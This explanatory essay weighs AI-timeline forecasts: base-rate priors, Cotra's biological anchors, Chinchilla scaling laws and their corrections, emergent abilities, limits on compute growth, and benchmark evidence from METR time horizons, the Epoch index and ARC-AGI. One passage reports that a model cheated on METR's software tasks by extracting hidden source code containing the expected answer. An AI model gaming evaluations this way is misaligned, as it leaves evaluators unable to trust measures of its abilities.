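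He converts his yearly figure by assuming that research effort in a typical field grows by 4.3% a year, and that doubling the research done so far is equivalent to about five doublings of compute. This turns 1/300 a year into roughly 1/6,300 for each 1% rise in compute.

From what a dollar would buy in 1956 to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, training compute grew by nearly 18 factors of ten. That is about 4,100 trials. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, compute has since grown about 3.6-fold a year. This adds some 770 trials by 2026, and would add about 1,290 more by 2036 if it continued. When v = 1, the chance of success within the next m trials is m / (1/ftp − 1 + n + m), so the ten-year chance is

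1,290 / (6,300 + 4,870 + 1,290) ≈ 10%

This is about four times the answer from counting years. If compute grew only a hundredfold over the decade, the answer would be 4%. Neither figure is evidence that more compute leads to AGI, because Davidson assumes a link between compute and AGI when he defines the trial.

His own estimates for AGI by 2036, made at the start of the decade, were 4% when counting years, 8% when counting researchers' work and 15% when counting compute. He combined these, gave a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. His central estimate for 2100 was 20%. He added that anyone who could already see that AGI would not arrive by 2025 should lower the 8% to 4.6%. That year has passed, so his central inputs now give 4.6%.

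Davidson has not tested the method on older technologies. He suggests listing what people in 1920 thought would be the century's big developments and checking whether the method would have given them sensible probabilities. The method handles guesses in an orderly way, but it will have no track record until somebody runs this test.

### The brain as a measure of difficulty

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, used comparisons with the brain to try to estimate how much compute would be enough and when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A system could meet this definition without being able to do every human task.

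Her method needs an estimate of the brain's computing power, and one way to get it is to count signals. A brain has very roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on about one signal a second. If imitating a signal takes 1 to 100 arithmetic operations, a computer would need 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Joe Carlsmith's median estimate, which Davidson uses, is 10¹⁵. Nobody can check such a figure directly, because it depends on how much of a neuron's chemistry matters for thinking.

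Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at about 10¹⁵ operations per second performs around 10²⁴ operations while growing up. This is the simplest version of what Cotra calls the lifetime anchor. Epoch AI's summary of her report, *Grokking bioanchors*, gives a higher starting figure of about 10²⁷ and a final median of 10²⁸. Cotra raised the estimate partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts.

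The evolution anchor is far larger. It includes all the computation in the nervous systems of every animal since the first neurons, on the idea that evolution was one long search for a brain design. Cotra assumed about 10²¹ creatures alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. Three further anchors are estimates of how much training a neural network as powerful as the brain would need. They differ in the horizon, meaning how long the model must act before its developers can tell whether a change made it better or worse. In the genome anchor, the model has about as many adjustable numbers as human DNA has bytes.

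| Anchor | Median training compute (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that every anchor was too low. She then projected how fast chips would get cheaper, algorithms more efficient and budgets larger. From these, she estimated an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052.

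*A concern about the evolutionary anchor* disputes treating the evolution anchor as an upper limit, as some readers do because evolution produced us. The paper argues that the figure covers only what happened inside nervous systems. A developer who repeated the search would also have to simulate a world for the animals to live in, which could take far more resources than storing text. Shulman and Bostrom's objection also applies, since a search as large as Earth's might almost always fail.

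### What happened when models passed the lifetime anchor

Google's language model PaLM, from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, more than a brain performs in thirty years by Carlsmith's estimate. PaLM did not transform the world, so predictions that a lifetime's worth of computation would be enough to do so with the methods of the time were wrong.

A newborn's brain already has a structure that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, while a neural network starts from random numbers. The lifetime anchor therefore leaves out much of the process that produces a human adult.

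Cotra's adjusted lifetime median is higher, at 10²⁸ operations. If training compute has grown 3.6-fold a year since GPT-3, the largest runs of 2026 use around 6 × 10²⁶ operations, which is still well short. But Cotra's figures are for 2020 algorithms, and Astral Codex Ten reports that algorithms have become about three times as efficient every year. After six years of such gains, today's largest runs would be equivalent to more than 10²⁹ operations with 2020 algorithms. Cotra assumed a limit on efficiency gains for each anchor, so this conversion may overstate the progress. If it is roughly right, the largest models have passed this median as well.

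Half of an anchor's probability lies below its median. Passing the lifetime anchor's median without transformative AI was therefore about 50% likely if that anchor was correct, and nearly certain if one of the larger anchors was. Cotra's weight on the lifetime anchor should fall from 5% to about 2.6%. The other weights barely change because she had put so little on the lifetime anchor. The evolution anchor, for example, rises from 10% to 10.3%.

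A harder test of Cotra's framework is close. If compute and efficiency kept improving at these rates, the largest models would pass the 10³² median in about two years and 3 × 10³⁴ in about five. Cotra gives those two anchors 45% of her total weight. If models went well past both without a transformative effect, that would be strong evidence against her framework and against the idea that current methods need only more compute.

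### Do the anchors constrain the answer?

In 2022 Cotra brought her median forward to 2040. Her main error had been to underestimate algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, and had written that she spent less time on this than on any other part of the model. She had expected compute and efficiency together to improve about 3.6-fold each year, but they improved 10.7-fold.

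Reaching the middle anchor of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP would take 10¹¹ times the compute used to train GPT-3. If training compute grew 3.6-fold a year, that would take 20 years, and at 10.7-fold a year it would take 11. If Cotra's estimate for the brain were wrong by a factor of a thousand, the date would move by three to five years. Astral Codex Ten finds that dropping all the anchors except a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast.

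The blogger Nostalgebraist had similarly criticized the report for mostly restating an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. He was wrong to single out chip prices, but right that a complicated model could depend on one or two poorly researched numbers. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* notes that nearly every version of the model gives a high probability of transformative AI this century. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the versions share the same projections of spending and chip prices.

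David Roodman reviewed the draft in 2020 and objected mainly to its "ecumenical" approach (*Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*). Averaging several anchors makes sense if one of them is probably right and nobody knows which, but it is much less helpful if they are all poor analogies. The anchors' medians range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹, so they don't show whether AGI is a few years or several decades away. They make it harder to claim that the required compute is obviously unattainable, since the smaller estimates are close to feasible.

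*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* goes further and argues that publishing an estimate with so many caveats was a mistake. This seems too strict, because Cotra set out each component separately, so later researchers could find the faulty one and replace it. One researcher did this with a later model by Davidson and got a date of 2030. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who distrusted the anchors altogether, also had a good reason to expect earlier dates. He argued that if scaling up existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, somebody would probably find a better method before then.

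### How much weight the base rate keeps

Davidson deliberately ignored what AI systems can do. He says such a prior is useless when much better information is available, as when predicting the next iPhone's release after Apple has announced the date. Our evidence about what current AI systems can do and how fast they are improving is weaker than an announced date, but it should now count for more than the base rate, because the base rate depends on a guessed first-trial probability that seventy years of failure have hardly tested.

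The prior still matters if the direct evidence is only moderately strong. Suppose the results are ten times as likely if AGI will arrive within ten years as if it won't. Someone who starts at the 2.6% from counting years should move to 21%, and someone who starts at the 10% from counting compute should move to 53%. If the results were a hundred times as likely, the two would move to 73% and 92%, and their starting points would matter less.

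Anyone who starts at 10% has already counted the growth in training compute, so they shouldn't raise their estimate again just because the models are larger. They should raise it if the larger models are more capable than they expected.

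## Does making models larger show that current methods will reach human level?

Definite expectations about how larger models will perform come mainly from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, training data and training compute. Researchers train many small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to larger models that nobody has built. The laws have held up fairly well, but they only predict how accurately a model guesses text, and no formula relates that accuracy to the ability to do human-level work.

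### The Chinchilla law

For the best-known scaling law, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. The training text ran from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The fitted formula, with rounded numbers, was:

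L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the loss, a measure of error that falls as the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Even a perfect predictor would have a loss of 1.69, because the preceding text doesn't fully determine the next token. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is that from limited training text.

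For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens need a hundred times the compute. The loss is then

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

At a loss of 1.94, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%, and at 1.81, about 16%. The avoidable error has halved, from 0.25 to 0.12. Another hundredfold increase would halve it again to 0.06, so each increase reduces the error by about half as much as the one before.

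Hoffmann and colleagues also tested their results by training a new model. Developers had been following a 2020 law by Kaplan and colleagues, under which a tenfold increase in compute should go to a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times more text. The 2022 results implied that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Gopher, a leading model of the time, had 280 billion parameters. With about the same compute, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model in the example, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, over seven points more than Gopher. The 2020 law had correctly predicted that larger models would improve, but developers who relied on it had used their compute inefficiently.

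### Errors in the fit

The Chinchilla formula had mistakes of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published graph, and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

They found two causes for the difference. Rounding the last exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped too early, which made the reported uncertainty far too small. Hoffmann and colleagues would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify a range that narrow. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check and got a range more than forty times wider than the published one, but confirmed that model size and data should grow together.

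The corrected formula predicts losses of 1.97 and 1.89 for the two models in the example. The original formula predicted 1.81 for the larger model, which is slightly below the corrected floor of 1.82 that no amount of compute could get below (though the floor is uncertain by about 0.03). The two predictions for the larger model differ by 0.07, more than half of the improvement that the original formula predicted.

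*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute widens between the models used to fit it and the model being predicted. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the reported parameter counts for some of the original models were about 5% to 7% higher than the standard formula for counting parameters gives. An error of nearly the same proportion at every model size mostly changes a coefficient in the Chinchilla formula rather than the exponents.

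Small experiments can also miss a real scaling law if they test too few training settings. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied settings such as how quickly the parameters change. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, they found no reliable law. With 256 combinations, they found an accurate one, even from models with as few as 4 million parameters. They still think scaling laws have "yet to fully deliver" on the promise of cheap experiments.

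### From predicting text to doing work

Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token, which isn't a task employers pay people to do. Nobody can tell from a loss of 1.81 whether a model can audit a company's accounts, and the formula has no term for that ability.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, or got worse. Results also depended on the experimental setup. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one group's experiments but closely followed a scaling law in another's. Some of the irregularity may come from poor measurement, since one task seemed to have no trend only because the models were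 too similar in loss.

A lower loss still goes with particular abilities, but researchers have to test models at that loss to learn which ones. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on the same text with the same network design performed equally well on various tasks when they had the same loss, whatever their size.

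Better scoring can improve predictions made from small models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers used small models to choose between training datasets. When they scored the probability given to correct answers, several well-known benchmarks were over 80% predictable from runs with 0.01% of the final compute. But predicting which dataset will be better is easier than predicting how good the final model will be. Predicting human-level work is harder still, because no existing model does all of it, so researchers have no such result to fit a curve to.

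### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. If emergent abilities are common, then today's failures are weak evidence that larger models will fail, but we also can't assume that larger models will gain the abilities today's models lack.

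*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most of the sudden jumps in ability as models grow come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and the model gets a point only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 3%, because 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03. If larger models get each digit right 70% and then 90% of the time, they will score 17% and 59%. Scoring only whole answers makes the steady improvement on single digits look like a sudden gain in arithmetic ability.

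Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family. The jumps in arithmetic scores disappeared when they gave partial credit. When they asked many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also looked at claims about BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, and found that more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

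This criticism doesn't explain every jump. Du and colleagues found tasks on which models improved only once their loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous scoring. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the probabilities models gave to right and wrong answers shifted abruptly back and forth during training, although performance on ten common datasets was stable. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), chance also affected whether training runs at the same scale succeeded or failed at a task. The probability of success changed gradually with scale, while results from single runs jumped. Sudden abilities are probably real but rarer than they seemed in 2022.

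All-or-nothing scoring is also sometimes appropriate. A tax return with one wrong figure is wrong, and a program with one bad line may not run. If a job has 100 steps that all have to be right, a model that is 99% reliable on each step finishes it 37% of the time, while one that is 99.9% reliable finishes it 90% of the time. Smooth progress can therefore produce a sudden change in which jobs a machine can do.

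### What developers have scaled since

The Chinchilla law covers pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since spent much more on reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for it in its o3 model as in o1. They studied the returns by training models on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

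R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share before training. A is the ceiling on R, C_mid is the compute that produces half the possible gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. If B is 1, training with ten times C_mid produces 91% of the possible gain, and training with a hundred times C_mid produces 99%.

Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. They measured success on held-out problems from the same collection, so this doesn't show that the curve would predict success at other kinds of work. The ceiling can also change. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%, and a larger model had a higher ceiling.

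It is less clear whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes a model use the ones it has more often. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on mathematics and compared each before and after training. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Most often, the trained model solved more problems than the original with one attempt but fewer with 1,024. This suggests that training favoured some lines of reasoning and suppressed others.

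There were exceptions. On a puzzle called BoxNet, training raised one model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt, and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. On a set of 240 questions, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of 16 answers by the original model. The original might have used it if it had given more answers, so this is weak evidence of a new ability. The training also lasted only 200 steps, compared with more than 7,000 in the longest runs by Khatri and colleagues.

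If reinforcement learning mainly reweights strategies a model already has, pre-training limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. But reweighting can still be very useful. For example, it could raise a model's success rate on a proof from one in a thousand attempts, which is of little use to a mathematician, to nine in ten, which is reliable enough to work with.

Developers can also spend more compute on each answer, by running the model many times or letting it reason for longer. In the BoxNet results, 1,024 attempts solved only 34% of the puzzles. If the original model had had a 3.8% chance on every puzzle, that many attempts would have solved practically all of them. Its chance on most puzzles must therefore have been close to zero, and further attempts would have helped little. Repetition also requires some way to recognise the right answer, such as running a program or checking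 a proof. Longer reasoning has diminishing returns too. OpenAI's o1 had to multiply its thinking time by the same factor for each roughly equal gain in accuracy on coding problems.

The third addition is agent software, which lets a model use tools, keep notes and carry out a task over many steps. Better software can make the same model more useful without changing its loss. Its gains are hard to separate from those of training, because Khatri and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with much of the models' skill as agents. The length of the tasks agents can complete has grown quickly, but all these methods contributed to that growth.

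### How long can the inputs keep growing?

Sarma and colleagues estimate that training compute for leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At that rate, the hundredfold increase in the worked example would take about three years.

Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves vary much more. Over ten years, the 30% a year that Cotra assumed would make a given amount of compute 14 times as effective, while the 200% that Astral Codex Ten reported would make it 59,000 times as effective. One reason for the disagreement is that the effect of an improvement depends on the size of the model. Khatri and colleagues found that some reinforcement-learning methods perform better than others in small runs but worse in large ones, so a multiplier measured on small models may not apply to the largest.

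Text may be the first input to run out. The Chinchilla results imply training on about 20 tokens per parameter, or about 45 trillion tokens for the largest runs of 2026, which use roughly 6 × 10²⁶ operations. Sarma and colleagues cite estimates that developers will use up the stock of good public text between 2026 and 2032. Many developers use more text than this ratio implies, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Models can generate new training data where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, but it is less clear what would replace human writing about law or management.

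The supply of power, chips and money grows too slowly to keep up with the growth in training compute for long. Suppose the largest training run costs $10 billion and needs one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. If training compute grows fourfold a year, and chips deliver 40% more compute per dollar and per watt each year, then cost and power must both grow almost threefold a year. After three years, the largest run would cost about $230 billion and need 23 gigawatts.

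Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta are spending enough to make the first steps of this possible. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that they planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77% more than in 2025. With chips improving by 40%, spending that grows by 77% buys about 2.5 times as much compute each year, which is less than the fourfold growth in training compute. Developers can make up the difference for a while by giving the largest run a bigger share of their chips, but that share can't keep growing, because they also need chips to serve customers.

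### Who expects the gains to continue?

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects models that are good at programming and research to help build the next generation, which will then be better at both. If he is right, algorithms could improve faster and replace some of the growth in compute. People who share his view also point out that scaling laws have held over many orders of magnitude, and see no reason for them to fail at any particular size. This is a fair argument that the loss will keep falling, but a much weaker argument that models will reach human-level ability. The breadth of what models have already learned, including skills that critics thought they could never learn from text, is better evidence that they will.

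The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that the gains can continue at the same pace, and expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute (2026). One of his concerns is the cost of inference, the computation a model does when it answers. A developer pays for training once, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every use. Inference cost matters more for some thresholds than others. For example, a system that matched experts at a thousand times their cost would not count as HLMI.

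Reinforcement learning has a similar cost problem, because developers could scale it quickly only while it was a small part of total spending. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would raise total training compute by only a third. The next tenfold increase would multiply the total by about 3.5, and the one after that by about eight. Once reinforcement learning makes up most of the total, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. Falling costs could offset some of this, but nobody knows how much.

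According to Sarma and colleagues, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who long led AI research at Meta, argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world, have no grounding in the senses and can't plan. He proposes systems that learn abstract representations by observing the world instead of predicting tokens. Ord's concern here is only a shortage of compute, but more compute for language models would not answer LeCun's objection.

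The amount of text that models need supports LeCun's view. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day for twenty years hears about 150 million words, while a model trained on 45 trillion tokens gets more than 200,000 times as many. People evidently either learn much more from each sentence or learn a great deal from seeing and doing. But LeCun has been wrong before about what models can learn from text. In 2022 he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, GPT-4 answered the question correctly.

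LeCun thinks human-level AI is possible. In 2024 he said it would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. He and Amodei disagree mainly about whether current methods are enough. Some sceptics go further and argue that current systems can't invent the methods that would replace them. If they are wrong about this, the limits of language models may delay human-level AI only briefly.

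### What would count as evidence

None of the four results below should noticeably change anyone's confidence that human-level AI is possible in principle.

| Observation | Current methods can reach human level | Human-level AI by a given date |
|---|---|---|
| Losses well above the fitted law | Somewhat less likely | Slightly less likely |
| Slower progress when compute growth slows | Little change | Less likely |
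| A plateau in abilities despite much more compute | Much less likely | Less likely |
| A large gain from a new method | Depends on the method | More likely |

If a model's loss is higher than a scaling law predicted, scaling may have failed, or the law may have been wrong to begin with. Improvement also shrinks as the loss approaches its floor, which is consistent with the law. Before concluding that scaling had failed, researchers would also have to rule out poor data and the kind of bad tuning that Lourie and colleagues found in small models.

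Both Amodei and LeCun should expect progress to slow after a cut in spending. Such a slowdown could even weakly support the view that compute drives progress. It would count against current methods only if they still needed more compute than anyone could ever supply. A plateau while compute keeps growing would be much stronger evidence against Amodei's view, if it appeared on unfamiliar tasks and not just on a saturated benchmark. Sarma and colleagues think the most informative results will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more.

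A successful new method would bring forward the expected date of human-level AI, whether or not language models can reach that level. Whether it would also support the claim that current methods are enough depends on what people counted as current methods beforehand, because the claim can't be tested if every successful invention counts as an extension of them. Success from more reinforcement learning on the same kind of network would support the claim, but success from LeCun's alternative would not, particularly if language models with similar resources kept failing at the same tasks.

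## What do test results show, and what do they leave out?

Scaling laws predict how well a model will guess text, so the only way to learn what work it can do is to test it on tasks. Researchers have built hundreds of benchmarks for this, and scores on most have climbed quickly. The scores are harder to interpret, because a model that gets 85% on an accountancy exam may still be unable to do an accountant's job.

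### Timing tasks on people

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, introduced a measure called the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

METR first pays professionals in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. Training a simple classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, takes about 45 minutes. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes a much longer task, writing code that matches payments made in different currencies and time zones. It has a 3,000-word specification and takes an expert nearly 24 hours.

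The model then attempts every task about six times, with software that lets it run programs and read files, and another program scores each attempt. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. It can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon, the value of t at which p is 0.8, is h divided by 4^(1/β).

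If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of four hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would spoil the result.

The horizon measures difficulty, not the time a model spends working, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A thousand separate one-hour problems also don't count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them in an hour.

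| Model | Released or tested | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
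| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | unreliable |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 to over 270 hours | unreliable |

(The Claude models are Anthropic's, and the others are OpenAI's. A correction that METR made in March 2026 lowered some recent estimates by up to 20%, and the figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 date from before it.)

The estimated pace depends on the starting year. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 3.6 each year, and the last by 17.

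The rate also depends on the choice of tasks. METR got the 89-day figure after enlarging its collection from 170 tasks to 228. The old collection gave 109 days for the same period. The new tasks cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new collection is better, but another careful choice of tasks could have given a different rate.

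An exponential curve fits the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line. That doesn't rule out a plateau, because a curve that eventually levels off looks exponential in its early part. METR has seen no sign of slowing, and it notes that with only the early part of the curve, small differences in the data can hugely change the predicted ceiling.

### Above 16 hours

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and it no longer has enough. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. A single extra success on these tasks can move the estimate by many hours. The lengths of long tasks are also less certain, because METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

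The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein as saying that such estimates are very noisy. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, makes the same point in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. The table is good evidence that models went from tasks that take minutes to tasks that take hours in three years, but it gives very little indication of whether progress sped up again in 2026.

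GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model that METR had tested with its standard software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon is estimated at either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counts such attempts, and METR (2026) considers neither number a sound measurement.

METR has since changed what it measures. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 relied on five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a tight budget (METR, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

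Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker where the work calls for judgement. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

These results cover only software and AI research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other work, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. Time horizons grew at similar exponential rates in many fields, but from very different starting points. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so there is no single time horizon for AI.

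### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI took a different approach and combined many benchmarks into one scale. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The slope, a, is larger for benchmarks on which a small gain in capability makes a big difference to the score. Epoch fits all the values together, so it can place GPT-4 and a 2026 model on the same scale even if they have no useful benchmark in common. GPT-4 would fail everything on the new tests and the 2026 model would get full marks on the old ones, but models from the years between have scores on both.

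The S-shape also often leads people to underrate small gains near zero. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits he had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. A benchmark on which models look stuck near zero may be a year or two from saturation.

On Epoch's scale, whose units are arbitrary, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, o1 about 142 in December 2024 and GPT-5 150 in August 2025. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 167. Epoch found that the best score rose by roughly eight points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterward. The growth sped up at about the time developers began putting much more effort into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

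The pace has been fairly steady since. Epoch's more recent estimate is 14 points a year. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Anthropic is an exception. On the company's version, its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to a METR finding reported in The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Some of that rise was Anthropic catching up with its rivals, so it doesn't show that the whole field sped up.

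Each doubling of METR's 80% horizon has come with a gain of about five ECI points. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double roughly every 130 days, which is close to METR's figure since 2023. This match supports the arithmetic, but it isn't independent evidence, because the five-point rule comes from models that METR had already measured. The index also misses anything that all its benchmarks miss. If none of them includes a month of confusing work with other people, a model can gain 40 points without getting better at that kind of work.

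### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, a software engineer who doubted that larger language models would lead to general intelligence, built a series of tests for what he thought they lacked. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with enough training data. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new.

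His first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of coloured-grid puzzles that most people find easy. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should not help.

Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for five years. In December 2024 an early version of o3 scored 76%, or 88% with far more computation. By 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52 cents a puzzle.

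ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. It kept the grids but used puzzles that are hard to solve by blind search through possible rules and often require several rules at once. The best models scored below 5%. Eleven months later, Google reported 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, is a set of small video games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, and remember what worked. People can solve all of the games. The best model at release scored 0.5%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. On 3 September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

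The two scores differ because the same model was run with different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes each state of the game to the model and manages its notes. The foundation got 62.7% with its Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and it uses that figure for comparisons. The 99.9% came from a harness with features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task.

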